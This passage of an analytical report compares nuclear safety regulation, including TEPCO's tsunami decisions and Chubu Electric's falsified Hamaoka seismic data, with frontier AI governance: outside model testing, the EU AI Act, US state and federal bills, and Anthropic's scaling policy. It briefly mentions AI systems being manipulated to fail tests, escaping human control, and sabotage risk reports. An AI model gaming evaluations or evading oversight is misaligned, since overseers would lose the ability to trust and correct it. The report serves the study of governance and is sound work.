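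In November 2019 Suzuki's team interviewed an unnamed TEPCO executive. The executive said that the requirements did improve safety to some extent, but that once a company had met them, further effort was not seen as necessary, either within the industry or in its dealings with the NRA. TEPCO had an interest in lighter rules, which is a reason to treat the remark with caution. It was also an awkward admission, because TEPCO had promised two years earlier to go beyond the standards. The interview took place four months before the draft that omitted that promise.

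Suzuki proposes that the NRA set objectives, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident. Each operator would work out how to achieve them, and the NRA would check the result and license it. His model is Japan's Financial Services Agency, which estimates how likely a bank is to fall below the minimum standards and discusses its concerns with the bank before that happens. Suzuki thinks the NRA cannot do this because it confuses independence with isolation.

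Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, replied that the public would become suspicious if the regulator talked to operators in private. He wanted every discussion to be "fully open", partly because operators then "couldn't say anything peculiar". If the discussions became a formality, he said, the public would notice and the participants would lose credibility. Suzuki answers that a distrusted company can hardly ask for a more efficient rule in public. He adds that, according to press reports, NRA members had settled their policy on volcanic ash in private before debating it publicly.

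Tanaka has the stronger case on openness. In 2002 a TEPCO employee talked NISA out of demanding a tsunami calculation, and in March 2011 the company got officials to soften a warning, both times in private. An operator with a good argument for changing a rule may find it somewhat less convenient to argue in public, but doing so lets people see who asked for what.

The voluntary severe-accident measures before 2011 are a harder test for Suzuki's proposal, because companies that were free to choose their methods installed equipment weaker than the regulated systems. The 2006 guideline also set something like an objective, that plants should survive even extremely rare tsunamis, and TEPCO spent the next four and a half years waiting for someone else to define which tsunamis those were.

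Suzuki could fairly reply that those arrangements lacked the second half of his plan, in which the regulator confirms that the operator has met the objective. NISA did not insist on this confirmation. Still, an objective such as preventing harm to residents gives an inspector little to measure. The NRA would have to set a numerical target, employ people able to challenge the operator's calculations, and stop plants that could not show they met it. It would also have to keep some fixed requirements. A rule requiring a filtered vent at every plant may be crude, but a company cannot avoid it by commissioning another study.

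The new system also involves more than homework. The Act requires operators to follow the latest knowledge, the NRA can apply new rules to old plants, and TEPCO's safety programme contains an open-ended promise. The criticism is more accurate about how companies may respond to these duties than about the duties themselves.

### How Chubu Electric made one wave look average

Chubu Electric Power, Japan's third-largest utility, went further than treating a pass as proof of safety. Its only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, is on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where a very large earthquake is expected. The company shut down its reactors in 2011 at the government's request, then applied to restart Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015.

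An applicant must calculate the design-basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and selected the one closest to the average as the "representative wave". Its employees had actually picked that wave first and then chosen the other 19 to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

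Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulations give peak accelerations of 800 to 1,600 gal, with an average of 1,200. An engineer who wants a figure of 1,000 can choose a wave near 1,000, keep running the model to get 19 others spread evenly around that figure, and discard the rest. The average of the 20 waves is about 1,000, and the chosen wave is the closest to it. A reviewer who sees only those 20 will find no error in the arithmetic, because the evidence of the selection is in the discarded runs.

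A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments of ground motion and found improper practices in at least 208 of them, including false explanations and concealment. The falsification began around 2012 at the latest, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). That was before Chubu applied for a restart and before the new standards took effect, so their strictness cannot fully explain the falsification.

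The committee put more weight on pressure from top managers. They had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the permit team when the review dragged on, according to *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Whistleblowers reported the falsification in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns. A whistleblower's tip eventually led to months of investigation, and the NRA suspended its review in December 2025. Chubu publicly acknowledged the problem on 5 January 2026.

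On 14 September 2026 Chubu announced it would withdraw both applications. Its president, Kingo Hayashi, and its chairman, Satoru Katsuno, said they would step down at the end of the month, although the investigators had not linked either of them directly to the manipulation. Hayashi said the company would apply again after reforming itself.

Hayashi's successor, Minoru Yasui, submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister on 26 November and vowed to reform the company as if dismantling and rebuilding it. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), Chubu also announced action against seven former executives. It asked Katsuno, president at the time of the misconduct, to return the equivalent of half of six months' pay. A former head of the nuclear civil engineering department will return half of two years' salary. The company did not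 punish Hayashi because it had not confirmed that he was directly involved. The department head thus received the heavier penalty, although the investigators had traced much of the pressure to the top of the company.

### Deceiving a regulator and deferring to one

TEPCO's failing in 2008 was to defer to the regulator's standard despite its own evidence, but it did not falsify the result. Chubu faced a stricter standard and gave the regulator a false account of how it had met it. TEPCO also withheld the 15.7-metre estimate from NISA for almost three years. Withholding evidence is different from falsifying it, but both leave the regulator to judge a plant without evidence that the operator has.

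The remedies differ as well. A better standard would probably have changed what TEPCO built, since the company raised its seawater pumps when the accepted method gave a higher wave in 2002. But a better standard would not stop a company that falsifies its data, and might give it more reason to cheat. To catch deception, a regulator needs access to all the simulation runs, staff who can repeat them, and a safe way for employees to report what they know. In the Hamaoka case, the decisive lead came from a whistleblower after more than a decade of review.

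Both companies nevertheless tried harder to win the regulator's acceptance than to assess the hazard accurately. Managers at both worried about a review that threatened their reactors' operation, and employees who understood the problem could not get them to act on it. People inside each company knew things the public could not learn from the official figure. Hamaoka's reactors stayed shut throughout the review, so nobody ran them based on the false data, whereas Fukushima Daiichi was operating when the tsunami came.

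Under Suzuki's alternative, operators would choose their own ways of meeting an objective, so the NRA would have to rely even more on their calculations. The Hamaoka case suggests that the NRA would also need to see the results operators discarded as well as those they submitted.

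## Who is responsible for safety under AI rules and outside testing, 2023 to 2026

A Japanese utility may not start a reactor until the NRA is satisfied that the reactor meets the safety requirements. An AI developer needs no such permission to release a new model in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Governments there have instead described the developer's responsibility in declarations, offered to test models, and passed laws about what developers must assess, write down and publish.

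### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. This resembles the nuclear principle that the operator has prime responsibility for safety, but it is looser because the declaration does not call the developers' responsibility "prime" or say whether they can delegate any of it.

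A smaller group of governments and ten technology companies discussed testing on the second day. According to the chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they regarded safety as "a shared responsibility". Developers would devise and run safety tests and fix the problems they found. Governments would be responsible for the overall framework, including standards, and play a growing part in ensuring that outsiders also tested the models. This division of work is sensible, but nobody at Bletchley added anything like the IAEA advisory group's earlier statement that the work of regulators in no way diluted the operator's responsibility.

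Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate".

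At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But the laws that American states have since passed still let developers set the thresholds.

The companies also promised to look for further safety measures as needed "to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". The IAEA's principles require more of nuclear operators, who must reduce exposure as far as they reasonably can even when they are within the dose limits. A developer just below its own threshold has kept its Seoul promise even if a cheap measure would halve the remaining risk. The companies also agreed to take account of emerging best practice, which might require them to do more, but they didn't specify how much more.

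### What government tests do not certify

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Three months later, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute said that its tests were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". It offered feedback without any warranty of accuracy and called itself a "secondary check" rather than a regulator. It also said it was not responsible for release decisions, which rest with the company that built the model.

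In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, which took that name in 2025, argued that the science was too young for outside tests to serve as certification. Testers try different prompts, extra training and added software tools to bring out what a model can do, but they cannot be sure that a determined user would not get more out of it. Systems might also be manipulated to fail particular tests. Time before a release is also short, and the quickest automated checks take one to two weeks including the report, while the most thorough tests can take several weeks.

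A clean test result therefore has the same weakness as the quiet historical record off Fukushima. Either could mean that the danger is absent, or that nobody has looked in the right way or for long enough.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having earlier signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, and that developers supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. An industry association welcomed the arrangement as a way to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*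 (2026). CAISI's predecessor and the British institute jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, and described their findings as preliminary and limited by time and resources.

TEPCO could point out that NISA had accepted its estimate of tsunami height. A developer cannot fairly cite these tests in the same way, because the testers have said in advance that testing a model does not mean approving it. Customers and politicians who hear that a government has tested a model may still assume it was cleared, though this is a guess.

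### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any American law now in force. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that these risks come from what a model can do, whatever its intended use, and that the Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

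The Act does not specify how safe a model must be. The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025 for companies to sign if they wish, fills in some of the detail. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

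Signatories must also look for risks beyond these four, using what they know about their own model and similar ones to consider possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter also gives precaution a role where there is too little scientific data for a full assessment.

The JSCE method used a fixed list of earthquake sources and did not include this kind of open search. A signatory with evidence of a fifth serious danger could not leave it out just because only four are listed. But the company first judges whether the danger counts as systemic, and it sets the level of risk it considers acceptable. The Commission can dispute these judgements. Even after the company has decided to release a model, the Commission can require safety measures or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

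The code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. This is the nearest equivalent in AI regulation to the IAEA's rule that compliance does not relieve the operator of responsibility. It is narrower, though, because it addresses only whether following the code satisfies the Act, not whether satisfying the Act is enough for safety.

Signing the code brings some legal advantage. A company may rely on the code to show that it meets the Act, and the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Once European standards bodies adopt a formal standard for these models, a company that meets it will be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Such a standard would be the closest parallel to the JSCE method, since it too would be a technical document from outside the regulator that settles most arguments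 about whether a company has done enough.

None of this protects a company from claims by people it has injured. The EU abandoned a planned AI liability directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, so claims there depend mostly on national law and on a revised directive on defective products. That directive covers software, does not require the victim to prove negligence, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

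### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk before it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

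Under SB 53, the developer sets the thresholds and no official has to approve them, so the law sets no minimum level of safety. It requires the developer to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer would violate this rule if it published a reassuring figure while holding an alarming one that it believed. The rule is harder to apply to a result like TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami estimate, which managers classed as a trial calculation. A developer might argue that an exploratory study was not one of the assessments under its framework and so did not have to appear in the summary.

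New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have set a minimum level of safety, though a vague one. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, again leaving developers to set their own safety thresholds. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

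Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An outside auditor can discover that a company is not following its published framework, which someone who only reads the framework cannot. But if the auditor can only check compliance with the framework and has no authority to judge the framework itself, a developer that has promised little will pass easily.

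### A federal minimum

A bill now before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), separates these two kinds of audit. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them every year. Large developers would also hire an auditor each year to check that they were complying with their frameworks. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, although the developer could pay for the audit.

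The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. Under the bill, measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both.

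This is a test of safety rather than paperwork, but a company could pass it with a dangerous model. In an invented example, a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, a tenth of the benefits, so the model passes. The developer and its customers would collect most of the benefits, while other people might suffer the damage. The bill also has no rule for what to do when experts' probability estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, which was the difficulty with the tsunami forecast.

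The drafters did give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer did not carry out. Academics and utility employees on the JSCE's subcommittee faced no comparable penalty if their list of earthquakes was too short.

The developer would still decide whether to release a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. This power is substantial, but imminent catastrophe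 is a high threshold, and TEPCO's 2008 estimate, for an earthquake expected perhaps once in several centuries, would hardly have met it.

The table compares the rules. The three state laws appear together because they share a model.

| Rule | Minimum level of safety, or the company's own document? | Does responsibility continue after compliance? | Does compliance bring legal protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
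| EU AI Act and code of practice | A general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks; the company proposes what is acceptable and the Commission can object | Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act | Yes, towards the Commission; not against injured people |
| California, New York and Illinois | The company's own document, with yearly outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Duties under other laws continue | No safe harbour |
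| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Minimum requirements for the document, and a verdict on adequacy for the largest developers | Generally applicable laws continue | The sponsors' summary contains no safe harbour |

SB 53 provides that its duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a developer can still be sued for ordinary negligence. But that provision does not explicitly require the developer to act on a danger that the rules do not mention.

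### Safe harbours

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would create a safe harbour for AI developers. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Under the bill, a developer that published technical details of its model would be immune from some lawsuits over errors made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals used the model. The immunity would not cover recklessness. The bill was aimed more at everyday professional mistakes than at catastrophes, and Congress has not passed it.

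Kierans and colleagues base their proposal for AI liability on nuclear law. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at roughly the insurance the industry can obtain. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices and offer a similar cap to those who take part. The conditions would be demanding, since a developer would have to document how it engaged with new dangers and what risks it had traded off. They concede that capping liability would not limit the harm. The scheme would depend heavily on the certifier, because a certified company would have less to lose from a danger the certifier missed.

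Without a safe harbour, American courts would usually ask whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already matter here. A company may look careless if it ignores them, and presumably looks careful if it follows them. But following custom is not a complete defence. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radio receivers, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake.

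That reasoning is stricter than what the Japanese courts applied to TEPCO's executives. Under the tugboat rule, whether TEPCO should have installed doors costing 33 million yen would be a serious question regardless of what other utilities were doing. Nobody knows whether an American court would apply the rule as firmly to a frontier model, where experts disagree about both the danger and the remedy.

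### Who may set stricter rules

The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement suggesting that federal law already displaced parts of laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law.

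Congress can override state AI laws. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

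The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The bill went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

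Trahan has since changed position. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so floor preemption has better prospects than it had in July. As of early December 2026, the state laws still stand.

A federal override of state AI rules would limit what states may demand, while companies would remain free to do more. But any error in the federal standard would do more harm. Japan had one accepted tsunami method for all its plants, and when that method left out a tsunami source, no other authority could require a higher wall. A state with its own rules can at least ask about a risk that the federal government has overlooked. However, developers may then have to satisfy several sets of rules that differ in detail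 but provide similar levels of safety, and the override's sponsors reasonably argue that a uniform standard would spare them this.

### Two ways a ceiling could form

A company might do only the minimum that others require. In nuclear power, TEPCO admitted in 2013 that it had treated compliance as sufficient. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear governance before the accident. They fear that AI developers could repeat it with models used only inside the company, where outsiders cannot see them.

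It is still conjecture that AI developers will stop at outside minimum standards, partly because so few exist. American state laws set none, and the EU's formal standard does not yet exist. The danger will grow if Congress creates minimum requirements or if meeting a European standard becomes the normal way to prove compliance. Pressure from insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts could reduce it. Nuclear industry research cited by Kierans and colleagues found that all three increasingly judge operators on more than minimum compliance. It is uncertain whether insurers will do the same for frontier AI developers, because the worst losses could exceed anything they would cover.

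The other possibility is that a company writes its own framework and keeps it modest because the law makes it enforceable. Suppose one developer promises to run a certain safety test every month but runs it only ten times in a year, while another promises to run it once a year and does. Under a law like SB 53, only the first risks a penalty, even though it did ten times as much testing, so a lawyer at either company would advise promising less.

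The text of the law shows this incentive. It is conjecture to say that developers have weakened their frameworks because of it, unless their documents or staff show that reason. TEPCO may have responded to a similar incentive when its draft of a binding safety programme left out two of the duties it had promised in 2017. But the company gave a practical reason for its wording, so the episode does not prove that it left them out for fear of enforcement.

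A remedy for one of these two problems can worsen the other. If a government sets minimum contents and thresholds for every framework, companies can no longer promise almost nothing, but they can stop at the official figure. If it leaves the thresholds to the companies, they have no official figure to cite in their defence, but a company wary of making commitments can promise very little. An outside judgement of adequacy, like the one the FRONTIER Act would require for the largest developers, could help with both problems, provided that the verifier sees the results a company would rather not publish. Lowering the penalty for missing promises that exceed the legal minimum would also make such promises less risky to make.

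## What TEPCO's conduct implies for AI developers

Current AI laws largely let developers decide how to study dangers and how much risk to accept, so researchers have looked to older industries for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Many concern bombs, arms races and treaties, but a newer group deals with domestic safety regulation and draws on nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance.

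Authors in the newer group want developers to look for harms before they occur and to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Some recommend "affirmative safety", a principle of modern nuclear regulation that requires developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below a set level. Hatz found these authors quite optimistic about adapting proven methods to AI. TEPCO's record is a reason for more caution, because Japan already had licensing, safety guidelines and periodic reviews before 2011.

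Kierans and colleagues draw on Fukushima to compare a reactor meltdown with an AI system that escapes human control, and set aside the analogy with nuclear weapons. They cite Juraku and Sugawara's finding that Japan's nuclear governance encouraged "automated decision making", which presumably means following procedure without fresh judgement. That description fits TEPCO's reactor designers, who worked to whatever wave height the tsunami specialists gave them. It fits the July 2008 decision less well, because Sakae Muto heard the specialists' case twice before he chose to wait. At an AI company, decisions could be literally automated if staff let models assess risks for them.

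Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, worries that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. Nuclear power at least has a standard scale for classifying incidents, so people in different countries can quickly understand how bad an accident is.

### Five duties and an invented case

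The five duties below are inferences from TEPCO's conduct, since none of the Fukushima inquiries wrote for AI developers. Readers who judge that conduct differently may reject some of the duties.

| Duty | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|
| Assess hazards that no standard lists | Calculated a tsunami from the unlisted stretch of trench, but six years after the forecast |
| Act on a credible estimate before experts agree on it | Kept the accepted height while the JSCE studied the question |
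| Put catastrophe on the board's own risk list | Listed lost trust and lost output, but not a severe accident |
| Take interim measures during a study | Did not seal the buildings, although staff had proposed it |
| Disclose one's influence on standards | Pressed officials in private in 2002 and 2011 |

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages electricity use for homes and factories, switching equipment on and off to save money. One of its engineers simulates a region where 300,000 customers use the agent. In 3 of 200 simulated heatwaves, the copies react to the same price signal within seconds of one another, and the jump in demand blacks out the region. No rule addresses this danger, and outside testers have only run one copy at a time.

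The engineer has already begun to assess an unlisted hazard. The developer has a duty to pay for the follow-up work, even though no regulator will ask for it. The developer cannot simulate everything, so it should start with the dangers it is unusually well placed to notice. For example, only the developer knows how many copies of its model are running in each region.

Colleagues object that the engineer copied one factory's settings across the whole region, much as TEPCO's engineers borrowed the fault model of an earthquake further north. The objection is fair, but it doesn't reduce the risk to zero. The simulation gives a 1.5 per cent chance of a blackout in each heatwave. If there are five heatwaves a year, the chance of at least one blackout is

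1 − (1 − 0.015)⁵ ≈ 0.073

or about 7 per cent a year. A manager who thinks there is only one chance in five that the simulation is right should still put the risk at about 1.5 per cent a year. That may be too little to justify withdrawing the product, but it is plenty to justify a cheap precaution.

One such precaution is to make each copy wait for a random time, up to ten minutes, before it switches anything, though customers would save slightly less money. Like a watertight door, the delay would help whether the true risk was 7 per cent or 1 per cent. The company could add the delay within days and limit the number of customers in each region. It could then commission a proper study with the grid operators, without taking almost eleven months to do so as TEPCO did. It should also set a date for the result and keep the precautions until then.

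A company can make this easier by deciding beforehand what it would do. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would make them act and what resources they would commit. A company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its trigger occurred. Participants would have to set their triggers carefully, because false alarms, Mengesha notes, erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. A ten-minute delay is a good first response partly because it does little harm if the alarm proves false.

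The board's risk list should include the blackout and describe it as harm to the public. If managers record it as "damage to reputation", better publicity may look like the cheapest remedy. The engineer should also be able to reach the board without going through the head of sales, whose targets depend on signing up more customers.

Finally, suppose the company's employees sit on a committee drafting a standard test for AI agents, and the draft tests one copy at a time. The company should tell the committee and the authorities about the simulation, and publish the positions its employees took on the draft. It can withhold details that might show an attacker how to cause a blackout, but it shouldn't stay silent just because the results are uncertain. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that even after the accident, TEPCO disclosed only confirmed facts and held back what it considered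 uncertain or inconvenient.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recently had to make a similar decision about an uncertain danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, every other danger could arrive much sooner than expected.

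The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 9. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, multiplying the scale by 9 × 9, or 81.

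On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision came from "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic did not base the decision on what it had observed in current models. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

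Anthropic treated a forecast as enough to consider a threshold crossed, which TEPCO would not do. Zinner explains that waiting would be risky because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test results show it. Anthropic had admitted on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

But TEPCO also obtained its estimate in good time, and it failed in what it did next. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour, and publishing its findings subject to outside review. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. It did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

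The policy also leaves a gap in outside review. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if it covers a model that crosses this threshold. If the company counts as having crossed the threshold only because it expects a future model to do so, that requirement may not yet apply to any model it has.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's earlier account of the same acceleration is less reassuring. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

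METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read both versions. It calculated that figures in the private one implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

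The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's later estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. A range that wide could not show whether the true figure was above or below 2. METR also tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

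Anthropic's case resembles TEPCO's only in part. In both, the public learned the more reassuring version first. But TEPCO's private estimate was almost three times its official one, and the company long withheld it from the regulator. Anthropic's two versions differed much less, and it gave the private one to a reviewer who was free to publish a disagreement.

Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. Under the new wording, the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. A company that writes its own standard can change it without persuading a committee of engineers. There is no evidence that Anthropic revised the threshold to avoid meeting it, and it declared the revised threshold met four months later, which counts against that suspicion.

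Anthropic has taken at least one interim measure. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, instead of relying solely on those judgements. This resembles fitting watertight doors at a nuclear plant while the tsunami study continues, although a report reduces the risk only if it leads to better safeguards.

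The company's internal rules address some of the problems that TEPCO's engineers faced. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives the reports and the decisions based on them. An outside firm checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. TEPCO passed a review of its safety culture in 2010, when it still had not acted on its tsunami estimate.

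### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

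The current policy ties several commitments to what rivals do:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
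- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by the risks others already pose, its board and the trust that helps govern it must explicitly approve the risk report.

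Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops, careless ones will set the pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The combined chance is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. If one stops, it falls to about 3.0 per cent. The pause would do more harm than good only if the risk from each of the others rose by about a third, to over 1.33 per cent. That could happen if they relied on the careful company's safety research, or if they took its customers and expanded faster, but the claim needs evidence. Anthropic's policy does require it to publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing when it relies on this reasoning.

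The argument is also much stronger against a pause than against cheap safeguards. In the electricity example, a rival leaving out a random delay would be no reason for the company to do the same.

A developer can thus use a rival's conduct in place of the regulatory minimum. TEPCO compared itself with an accepted method, but a developer might compare itself with its least careful competitor. That could be worse, because nobody designed the competitor's safeguards as a standard. Anthropic also has a financial reason to favour this comparison. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's original filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. Anthropic's threshold is supposed to warn of that same acceleration.

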